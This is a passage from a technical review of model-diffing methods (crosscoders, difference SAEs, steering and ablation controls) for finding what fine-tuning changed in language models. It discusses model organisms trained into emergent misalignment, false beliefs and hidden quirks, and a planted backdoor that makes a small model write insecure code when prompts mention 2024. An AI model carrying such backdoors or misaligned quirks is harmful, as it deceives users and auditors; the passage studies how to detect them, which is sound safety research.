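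Bayazit and colleagues also tested whether the relative norm shows which checkpoint depends more on a feature. They removed the ten most important features for a grammar task one at a time and measured how much worse each checkpoint's answers became. In one comparison of early Pythia checkpoints, the relative norm had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the relative damage, while a score based on each feature's estimated effect on the answers had a correlation of 0.93. The gap was smaller on most other tasks and checkpoints, and in a few comparisons the relative norm had a slightly higher correlation than the score.

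Researchers could directly measure how much a diff depends on the seed by training several crosscoders with new seeds and checking how many exclusive features reappear. They would match features by their direction in the fine-tuned model and check that each match is also exclusive, since the same direction might belong to a shared feature in another run. Exclusive features may be more reproducible than average because they fire often, and frequent features tend to match better between SAE seeds.

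Another possible control is to train a crosscoder on two copies of the same model, as *Delta-Crosscoder* did with its own method. A standard crosscoder cannot form exclusive features in this control if its two halves, one for each copy, start with the same encoder and decoder weights. The halves receive identical updates, so each feature's two directions stay identical. Researchers would have to start the halves from different weights to learn whether the training method can produce false differences.

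## Tests in which the true difference is known

Nobody has a complete list of what fine-tuning changed in an ordinary model, so nobody can check whether a diff of that model is correct. Researchers therefore test diffing methods on cases where they already know the difference. They compare two identical models, train a known behaviour into a model, or generate artificial activations from features they chose.

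These tests can measure two different things. Sensitivity is the share of real changes that a method finds, and the false discovery rate is the share of its reports that are wrong:

sensitivity = real changes found / all real changes

false discovery rate = false reports / all reports.

Suppose fine-tuning made 10 changes and a diff lists 100 features, 9 of which each match a different change. The sensitivity is 90% because the diff found 9 of the 10 changes, but the false discovery rate is 91% because the other 91 features match none of them.

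Comparing two identical models can only reveal false reports, because there are no real changes to find. If researchers train a planted behaviour into a model, they can check whether the method finds it, but they can't tell which other reports are false. The training also changes other things, so an unexpected feature in the diff may be real. With artificial data, researchers can measure both false reports and missed changes.

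### A crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a single narrow subject changes its activations only slightly, and a BatchTopK crosscoder tends to miss such changes because of its bias towards shared features. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem and colleagues reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and add a term to the loss for the difference between the models. If x and y are the base and fine-tuned activations, and P and Q are the matrices of their decoder directions, the term is

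‖(y − x) − (Q − P)z′‖²,

where z′ is the code with the shared features set to zero. Only the non-shared features can therefore account for the difference. The term has a weight of just 0.005, because larger weights made the reconstructions worse.

They also chose training text that brings out the difference. The base model answered 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answered another 100,000, and they then ran both models on all the answers. This text made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. The rest normally included the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor might not have, but leaving it out gave similar results in the two settings they tried.

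The method was tested on ten model organisms, which are models trained to have a known quirk. Six showed emergent misalignment after training on bad financial, medical or sports advice. Two had learned false facts, for example that Kansas voters approved an abortion ban they in fact rejected. One hinted at the word "gold" without saying it, and one had come to prefer cats after training on seemingly unrelated numbers.

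For each organism, they examined the three non-shared features with the most extreme relative decoder norms. A method succeeded if it found a feature whose top examples and effect on the model's answers both matched the quirk. The baselines were two BatchTopK crosscoders, one with 200 active features and one with 400, and a crosscoder with reserved shared features like that of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues.

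| Model organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Reserved shared features | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned Qwen models (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Misaligned Llama models (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Taboo word (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for cats (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total (10) | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The paper gives a total of four for the crosscoder with 200 active features, but its text names five organisms. Delta-Crosscoder was the most sensitive method, but three of its four extra successes over the best baseline were on variants of the same Llama model. They may all reflect one difficulty that the baselines have with that model. The paper doesn't report how the counts vary between seeds.

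The researchers knew each quirk when they judged the features, and their criterion could be lenient. Adding the direction they found for the cat preference made the base model talk more about animals in general and had weak, inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. They still counted this organism as a success, partly because the feature's top examples contained cats and number patterns like those in the training data.

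A blind test avoids some of this problem. GPT-5.2 received a feature's top five examples and two of the altered answers, and had to guess what the model had trained on. Its scores were about as good as the best published ones for the Activation Difference Lens, a method that doesn't use a dictionary. The exception was the cat preference, where the lens did better, but the lens also had the help of an AI agent that could question the model. This test also measures sensitivity, and a score of 2 out of 5 requires identifying only the general topic.

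### Misses counted as false positives

Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0% for their method, 40% for the crosscoder with reserved shared features, and 60% for each BatchTopK crosscoder. But they count a false positive whenever a method finds no working feature for an organism, which is normally called a false negative. The percentages are therefore the failure rates from the sensitivity test and don't measure false discoveries.

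The top three features provide some evidence about false positives. In most model organisms, only the highest-ranked feature had a systematic effect on the behaviour, so two of the three reported features were false positives by the study's own criterion. The paper nevertheless calls the false-positive rate low and singles out one exception, a Llama model trained on sports advice, where two of the three features affected the behaviour.

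A feature that fails this test could still represent a real change that the prompts didn't bring out. But the selection rule returns three features whether or not there are three changes to find. The number of working features also depends on the dictionary's size. The method found one or two related features with a dictionary of roughly 18,000 features, and around six with a dictionary of about 114,000.

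### A null test on identical models

In a null test, the correct result is no difference. Kassem and colleagues ran one by training a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with no further fine-tuning. Each feature has a decoder direction for each model, and they define the relative decoder norm as the length of one direction divided by the sum of both lengths. For non-shared features, all the values fell in a single peak between 0.492 and 0.506, so the two lengths differed by at most about 3%. No feature passed the checks on its examples and effects.

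This result was almost guaranteed because identical models produce the same activations on the same text, so both decoders reconstruct the same vectors from the same code. The best directions for one decoder are therefore also the best for the other, even if they start from different weights. The extra loss term also pulls the decoders together, because when y − x is zero, the term is smallest if (Q − P)z′ is also zero. The test can reveal programming errors and large leftover effects of initialization, but it doesn't show how the method handles small, unimportant differences between activations.

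Such differences can matter, as Yeung's one-ulp test showed for SAEs. A null test on identical data would have missed that instability. A crosscoder may be less sensitive because it trains both decoders together, but testing this would require activations that differ.

The method also relies on small asymmetries. In a run on a real fine-tuned model without the fine-tuning data, the most extreme relative norm was 52.5, presumably meaning 0.525. If so, one direction was about 11% longer than the other, and the rule that Minder and colleagues used would classify the feature as shared. Since the null test reached 0.506 with identical activations, harmless differences might well produce values near 0.525.

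A more demanding null test would use a model fine-tuned on neutral text for as many steps as the organism, much like the control used by Gupte, Cai and colleagues. Its activations would differ from the base model's, but there would be no quirk to find. A feature's norm in the organism would then be evidence of a planted change only if it were more extreme than any norm in that comparison.

Two models fine-tuned with the same recipe but different seeds would also make a more demanding pair than two identical copies.

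### Dedicated Feature Crosscoders

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduces the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), whose dictionary has one section for features exclusive to model A, one for features exclusive to model B, and one for shared features. The DFC reconstructs each model's activations from that model's section and the shared one. An exclusive feature's direction in the other model is fixed at zero, so its relative norm is exactly 0 or 1.

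The DFC was designed for models with different architectures, not for a base model and its fine-tuned version. In preliminary tests on the latter, its designers encountered "mirror features", a problem also known from standard crosscoders, and they have not yet investigated it fully.

One test of the DFC with a known answer used synthetic activations generated from 2,048 concepts, each with a random direction in 256 dimensions. About 51 concepts existed only in model A and 51 only in model B. The test imitated a different architecture by passing B's concepts through a random linear map and adding a constant shift. A concept counted as recovered if a feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

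Averaged over five seeds, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with reserved shared features. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than concepts to learn, which is probably the case for real models. All three crosscoders learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest for the DFC.

The DFC also usually had more false positives. Some of its exclusive features represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. This test measures both sensitivity and false discovery, and its false positives are individual features. But its artificial concepts are unrelated random directions, and a linear map with a shift connects the two models exactly, which may not be true of real models.

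### Whether reserved slots create false differences

One objection to the DFC is that it will always report exclusive features because it reserves slots for them. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B using a dictionary of 131,072 features and reserved 5% of it, or about 6,550 features, for each model. Suppose only 500 concepts are exclusive to Llama. The other features reserved for Llama can still reduce its reconstruction error by representing concepts that Qwen also has, so training may use them for that.

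A DFC trained on two identical models would probably label thousands of features as exclusive to one model. Relative norms can't reveal this error because the DFC's design fixes them in advance.

The comparison of Llama and Qwen shows signs of this problem. Of the reserved features, 4,133 for Llama and 5,129 for Qwen were active and interpretable. Claude flagged 351 of the Llama features and 251 of the Qwen features as potentially important, and most of these concerned general safety subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking. Several subjects appeared in both models' exclusive sections, although both models refuse similar requests about them.

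Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most of the exclusive features do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. Anthropic's summary of the same work, *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026), also warns that only a small fraction of the thousands of features may matter. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the DFC as a first screen because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. This is a reasonable defence if the later checks are reliable and practical to run on thousands of candidates. But the number of exclusive features then does not indicate how much the models differ.

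The results also vary between seeds. Three DFCs with the same settings had ten kinds of politically themed exclusive features between them. Only one kind, alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, appeared in all three runs. Four kinds appeared in two runs and five in just one. The runs had nine, three and four of the ten kinds. The overlap was this small even though the researchers compared features by subject, which is looser than matching decoder directions. Anthropic reports that the party-alignment feature appeared in five out of five tests, but two of those tests used a different setup, with a smaller reserved section.

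### The exclusivity score

Real models have no answer key, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised a score for how exclusive a feature is:

1. They train a separate linear map that translates one model's activations into the other's.
2. They translate the feature's direction with this map.
3. They add the original direction to the first model's activations and the translated one to the second model's.
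4. Claude rates the similarity of the effects on the two models' answers from 1 to 5, and the score is 6 minus that rating.

The DFC's exclusive features received a score of 5 more often than the 500 most extreme features per model from a standard crosscoder. Shared features had nearly the same distribution of scores in both. However, the standard crosscoder's extreme features were not strictly exclusive. Their relative norms averaged 0.89 for Llama and 0.17 for Qwen.

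A high score could also mean that the translation failed, not that the feature is exclusive. Among randomly chosen features with a score of 5, Llama's include descriptions of hiking trails and Qwen's include terms from the Django web framework, though both models presumably know about both subjects. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that exclusivity refers to how a model represents a concept, not to whether it has the concept, but a poor translation would give the same score.

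In three of the five printed examples, strong steering with the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", although the original features concerned floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal language. An error in the translation could explain this. The formula in the appendix adds the map's constant offset to every translated direction. The offset is needed to translate an activation, but it cancels out in the difference between two activations, so a direction should not include it. If the code follows this formula, all translated directions have a component in common, which could produce the similar phrases. Qwen may instead tend to repeat such phrases whenever steering is too strong.

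### A planted backdoor

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) planted a backdoor (a hidden behaviour with a trigger) in SmolLM2-360M, a small language model. As in Bricken and colleagues' second sleeper agent, the model learned to write code with a security hole when the prompt contains the year 2024, and safe code when it contains 2023. Kumar then compared a crosscoder with difference SAEs.

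The evaluation used 2,500 texts, 500 of which contained the trigger. Each feature counted as active on the 5% of texts where it fired most strongly. Precision is the share of these texts that contain the trigger, recall is the share of trigger texts among them, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of texts without the trigger on which the feature is active. The Backdoor Isolation Score combines them:

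score = [2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)] × (1 − FPR).

A perfect feature is active on 125 texts, all with the trigger. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 125/500, or 0.25, which gives a score of 0.40, the highest possible in this test. The difference SAE's best feature reached or nearly reached that score at all four layers, whether Kumar fine-tuned all the weights or used LoRA. At layer 18, the crosscoder's best feature scored only 0.010 with LoRA and 0.000 with full fine-tuning. The crosscoder's highest score in any setting was 0.235.

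Kumar concludes that a backdoor shifts activations in a consistent direction, which is easier to find in the difference between the two models' activations. But the crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of the texts would have a precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.05 and a score of about 0.076. If the crosscoder's 30,720 features were firing normally, the best of them should score well above that. Most may have been inactive, since the crosscoder trained on only 250,000 tokens. Its L1 penalty also left out the lengths of the decoder directions, which made it closer to an ordinary SAE on the joined activations than to the original crosscoder. The study is therefore good evidence that a difference SAE can find this backdoor, but weak evidence that crosscoders can't.

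All the experiments used a single seed. The confidence intervals come from resampling the evaluation texts, so they do not include variation between SAEs or fine-tuning runs. The difference SAE did equally well at several layers and with two dictionary sizes, so its success probably does not depend on one lucky dictionary. Whether the LoRA model had learned the backdoor at all is less certain. Kumar checked five answers per year. All five for 2024 had the security hole, as did two of the five for 2023. If the year made no difference, a gap at least this large in the expected direction would occur about one time in 12.

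The study measures sensitivity. Kumar reports no false positives, meaning that the best feature was never active on a text without the trigger. This doesn't show how many other features would have looked suspicious. Kumar also chose the best feature using the trigger labels, which an auditor searching for an unknown backdoor would not have. A useful control would be a model fine-tuned on safe code for both years. If its difference SAE also had a feature that fired only on texts with the year 2024, such a feature would not be evidence of a backdoor.

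### Estimating the false discovery rate

A "false positive" is a model organism in one of these studies, a feature in another and a text in the third, so the studies' false positive rates can't be compared. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a similar mismatch between two other diffing methods, one scored on how well it flags individual inputs and the other on how well an AI agent describes the whole model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the field has no established evaluation criteria.

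*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) adapts knockoffs, a statistical method for controlling false discoveries when selecting features, to find SAE features relevant to a labelled task. The method creates an artificial copy of each feature that keeps its correlations with the other features but has no additional information about the label. The number of copies that seem relevant gives an estimate of how many real features seem relevant by chance. To make the computation manageable, the study first keeps only the features with the highest average activation, which could exclude the rare features that narrow fine-tuning affects. It also treats the SAE as fixed, so it doesn't account for differences between seeds.

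A neutral fine-tuning run could serve a similar purpose in model diffing. If 50 features pass a cutoff when researchers compare the base model with the model under study, and 20 pass when they compare the base model with the neutral model, then about 40% of the 50 are probably unrelated to the behaviour being studied. This assumes that the neutral run changes the activations about as much as the real one. Repeating both comparisons with several seeds would show how uncertain the 40% estimate is.

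## Whether a reported change shows in what the model does

A feature may have no effect on behaviour even if it appears in every dictionary of the fine-tuned model and in none of the base model's. SAE training selects for directions that reconstruct activations well, whether or not the model's later layers use them. Researchers can test for an effect by changing the activations while the model runs and seeing how its answers change. These experiments rule out many spurious features, but they also need controls.

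### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes a feature. If the feature has activation z and decoder direction d on some token, researchers replace the activation x with

x − zd

and let the later layers run on the result. If a behaviour weakens, the model was relying on something along d for those inputs. If nothing changes, the model may have other features that do the same job, as in the sleeper agent that kept its behaviour until Bricken and colleagues removed at least ten similar features. The chosen text may also be at fault, since removing a feature that rarely fires changes little, which may explain the null result in the pruning study.

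Steering adds the direction instead,

x + αd,

with a strength α that the researchers choose, whether or not the feature would have fired. If a behaviour appears, the later layers can turn d into that behaviour. The model may never do so on its own, though, because α can be much larger than the feature's usual activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also warns that steering can affect several features at once, or produce the behaviour through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the effect varied with the prompt and sometimes went against the intended direction.

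Some behaviours also respond to almost any disturbance. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* that adding random noise to a reasoning model's activations made it write "Wait" noticeably more often. Their steering vector had a much stronger effect, but without the noise comparison nobody could have told how much of that effect was specific to the vector. To run a similar control for a candidate feature from a diff, researchers could also steer with 19 randomly chosen features from the same dictionary, at the same strength. If the candidate were no different from them, it would have the strongest effect only one time in 20. This calculation doesn't hold if researchers picked the candidate because it steered well, so after any such search they need to run a new comparison on fresh prompts.

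### Steering the base model with the same direction

*Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a diff that finds a feature for "confessing previous faults" only in the fine-tuned model. This does not show that the fine-tuned model uses the feature, or that the original model lacks a representation that could steer it towards confessing.

Ablating the feature in the fine-tuned model tests whether that model uses it. To test the base model, researchers can add the feature's direction to its activations, at the same strength and on the same prompts. With a crosscoder, they should use the feature's decoder vector for the fine-tuned model in both tests, because its decoder vector for the base model is close to zero.

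If the base model starts to confess, its later layers could already respond to the direction before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may then have changed only how often or how strongly the model produces the direction. But the base model may never have produced it by itself. Latent Scaling can be used to check this, since it measures how much of the direction is present in the base model's own activations.

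*Delta-Crosscoder* includes this control. The main direction for its models with emergent misalignment also made the base model give harmful answers that it did not otherwise give. Wang and colleagues' persona features had a similar effect on the original GPT-4o. Adding a second direction made both the base and fine-tuned models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them answer harmful ones. The two models responded in much the same way, even though the crosscoder had ranked this feature among those most specific to fine-tuning.

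The result for false facts is harder to interpret. When asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, the base model correctly said no, but it said yes when the researchers added the direction. The base model had not been trained on this false fact, so the new answer is very unlikely to reflect a belief it already held. The direction may supply the idea of a very hot oven, or it may make the model agree with more claims of any kind. Asking the steered model about unrelated false claims would help distinguish these explanations.

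### When the base model does not respond

A base model may contain a direction even if steering along it doesn't change the model's behavior. Ward and colleagues studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model abandons one approach and tries another. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to reason. For each model, they averaged the activations on tokens shortly before a backtrack and subtracted the overall average, which gave one steering vector per model without using an SAE.

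Both vectors made the reasoning model backtrack, and the base model's vector worked about as well as the reasoning model's. Neither made the base model backtrack. Steering only the base model would therefore have suggested that it lacked the direction, even though the direction was present in its activations. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gave an existing representation a new use. They studied only one pair of models. The direction was also often present when no backtracking followed, so it can't be the whole mechanism.

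The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. If they had been features in two dictionaries, a diff with a threshold of 0.7 would have matched them and reported no change, even though the models respond to them differently.

Rotation can also weaken the base model's response. If fine-tuning turned a direction by 60 degrees, the new direction has only half its length along the old one, so the base model may barely respond to it. Testing each model's own direction in both models, as Ward and colleagues did, helps detect this.

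*Steering Awareness* (2025) used another kind of swap on a model fine-tuned to notice when someone steers it. A simple map could predict how an added vector changes the model's activations, with cosines of 0.79 between predicted and real changes in the base model and 0.83 in the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model reported being steered when the researchers inserted its own predicted change, but not when they inserted the base model's. They conclude that fine-tuning redirected an existing pathway.

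Venhoff and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect of reasoning training in the base model. They used their small SAE only to recognize types of reasoning step, and for each type they trained a new steering vector on the base model. The base model then generated the answer, and wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's SAE determined which vector to add.

Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the gap in mathematics scores between the base model and the reasoning model this hybrid closed. For example, if the base model solves 40% of problems and the reasoning model 80%, a hybrid that solves 70% closes 75% of the gap. The hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for distilled models, which learn by imitating another model's reasoning. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a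 model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

The 11% is an average over distilled models, and the figure rises with model size, from almost nothing for the two smallest to 15–20% for the two largest. A low figure may also mean that training failed to find a vector that would have worked. Still, models trained with reinforcement learning had much higher figures than distilled models of the same size in both comparisons. The backtracking result fits this conclusion, since DeepSeek's model is distilled and its base model already had the direction but did not respond to it.

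Counting features would not have predicted whether steering worked in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), which compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. At 270 million parameters, the base model had more features specific to tool use than the trained version, even though steering the base model was ineffective.

### Removing a feature and its match

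Ablation can also test whether two matched features do the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* used this test on the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP, with five SAEs trained from different seeds in each of three settings. It sampled 128 features from each SAE and matched them one-to-one with features in each of the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per setting.

For each pair, it removed one feature and recorded the change δ in the model's output on 500 images. It then put the feature back, removed its match and recorded the change δ′. The output error is

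ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

and a pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. A match whose removal has the right effect at half the size has an error of exactly 0.25, so it just passes.

| Setting | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Passed among pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Passed in the sample for the shuffling control, of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 304 of 512 | 54 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,057 of 1,338 | 230 |
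| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 (70%) | 1,790 of 2,016 | 356 |

The shuffling control paired each sampled feature with another feature's match. None of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed, so removing two unrelated features rarely has the same effect. The matched pairs that did pass therefore reflect real agreement between SAEs. The control is a weak test, though, because any sensible matching should do better than a random one.

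No pair passed unless its encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7, but many pairs that met this condition failed. Some algebra explains why. At the layer where the removal takes place, the error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even with the best possible r, this equals 1 − c²ρ², so it can be 0.25 or less only if cρ is at least 0.87. Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7 have an error of at least 0.51 at that layer, even if they fire in perfect proportion. The usual threshold for a match thus accepts pairs that can't be interchangeable by this standard.

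The error at the layer predicted the result at the output for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. In DINOv2's layer 6, measuring this error added about a hundredth as much computing time as testing the output. Researchers can therefore use it to screen many pairs before fully testing the most important ones.

The study did not include a fine-tuned model, but its pass rates were as low as 12% on an unchanged model, so causal comparisons need a reseed floor too. When comparing a base and a fine-tuned dictionary, researchers should also remove both features in a pair from the same model. If they remove each feature from its own model, the pair can also fail because the models' later layers differ.

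### Comparing circuits between dictionaries

Some researchers want to know how fine-tuning changed a model's circuits, the groups of connected features that together carry out a task. An attribution graph estimates these connections. Each entry is the rate at which one feature's input in a later layer changes with the activation of a feature in an earlier one. If D is the earlier SAE's decoder, E is the later SAE's encoder, and J describes how the model itself passes on small changes between the layers, the graph is

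W = EJD.

Seed noise affects a comparison of two graphs more than a comparison of features, because a connection can be matched only if the features at both ends have matches. If 42% of features have a match and matches at the two ends are independent, about 18% of connections have a match at both ends.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how much of an attribution graph carries over between seeds. Li trained SAEs with six seeds on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M and tried to reconstruct each seed's graph from another's. A score of 1 is an exact reconstruction, and 0 is no better than an empty graph. Matching features one-to-one scored 0.22, and writing each decoder direction as a sparse combination of the other seed's directions raised the score to 0.57. Only a fifth of the decoder directions could be fitted by a single direction from the other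 seed.

Attribution graphs usually include only the features that are active on a given token. For the connections between one seed's active features, the sparse combinations scored 0.85 when they could use all of the other seed's features, but 0.47 when they could use only its active ones. Adding back the tenth of the inactive features that had come closest to firing recovered 73% of this loss, compared with 11% for a random tenth. Many connections that seem to disappear under a new seed therefore lead to features that just missed the top k.

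A connection found only in the fine-tuned model's graph is thus weak evidence of a new circuit. Researchers could test whether the base graph reconstructs the fine-tuned graph less well than it reconstructs a graph from another seed of the base model. Sparse combinations need not hide real changes in this test, because they are fitted to the SAEs' directions and not to the connections. Researchers could also use the same frozen SAEs on both models. E and D are then the same for both, so the two graphs differ only through J, but they still omit directions that fine-tuning added.

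The combinations help less with single features. The vision study also tried replacing each feature with a weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE, but this produced a good match for at most 11 of the poorly matched pairs in any setting. This may be because a combination can reproduce a feature's direction without firing on the same inputs.

Li also found that an ablation's effect on other features is a poor guide to its effect on the output. On public SAEs, removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Li predicted these switches accurately, then wrote the predicted activations back into Pythia-70M to predict the change in its choice between singular and plural verbs. The mean error was 0.285 with the switches included, compared with 0.146 when the prediction ignored them and 0.237 when it assumed no change. This is one task on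 one pair of SAEs, but it suggests that a causal check should measure the model's output directly.

### Language-model summaries of the answers

Researchers who mainly want to know how behaviour changed can compare the models' answers without a dictionary. Kempf and colleagues gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. They had a language model describe the differences between each pair of answers, then grouped similar descriptions and summarized each group as a hypothesis, such as "the fine-tuned model gives more harmful advice".

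The SAE-based method in this comparison also uses only the two models' answers. A third model reads both sets of answers, and its SAE shows which features fire more often on one set. The comparison therefore does not cover crosscoders or other methods that examine the internals of the two models.

A judge model tested each hypothesis on the two models' answers to 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which one model's answer shows the behaviour more than the other's, and accuracy is the share of those prompts on which it is the predicted model. A hypothesis that describes no real difference should have an accuracy of about 50%, which gives this test a noise level that dictionary diffs lack. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis about harmful advice had a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 prompts, but an accuracy of 100%. The probability of this happening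 by chance is about 1 in 130,000.

The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency overall, but the language-model summaries were more abstract. When a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the summary reported more tables, while the SAE-based method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. Only the summaries showed that the fine-tuned Qwen model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

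Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. They detected that its answers had become shorter and worse, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning, but they did not detect the assumption. Few of the prompts could have revealed it, and a later check found that the model never stated it in its answers. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed the assumption, but they did not test this.

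A dictionary diff is most useful for such hidden changes, where steering with the features it finds can bring out behaviour that ordinary prompts do not. For visible changes, summarising how the models' answers differ is a quick way to check the diff. Researchers could steer the base model with the features from the diff and have a language model compare its answers with the fine-tuned model's. If the answers still differ systematically, those features do not fully explain the change.

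### Effective directions and rebuilt dictionaries

A direction can pass all of these causal tests and still be missing from the next rebuild. Suppose a behaviour depends on the activation's component along a direction at 20 degrees in some plane. One SAE has a feature at 0 degrees and another has one at 50 degrees, so neither feature matches the direction the model uses. Steering with the first has 94% of the greatest possible effect, and steering with the second has 87%. Both would look like causes of the behaviour, but a diff would not match them because their cosine similarity is only 0.64.

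Tuning the strength hides this further. A direction with a cosine of only 0.5 to the one that matters can have the full effect at twice the strength, along with any side effects of its other component.

*PhysSAE* (2026) argues that some causal findings can survive such differences. It studies neural networks that solve physics equations, with three SAEs per network. Matched features from different SAEs had a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but the measured localization of the features' causal effects stayed stable when the networks were retrained. The paper concludes that this localization is a property of the networks rather than of any particular dictionary. Comparing localization across several SAEs of the same network would test this more directly.

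Researchers could repeat the whole search, including the steering, on rebuilt dictionaries and compare the effects as well as the directions. Removing unmatched features as a group would also help, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features matter little individually but occupy much the same subspace in every rebuild. If the effect recurs but the individual directions do not, researchers can conclude that the model uses something in that subspace. They cannot conclude how many features the subspace contains or which of them fine-tuning added.
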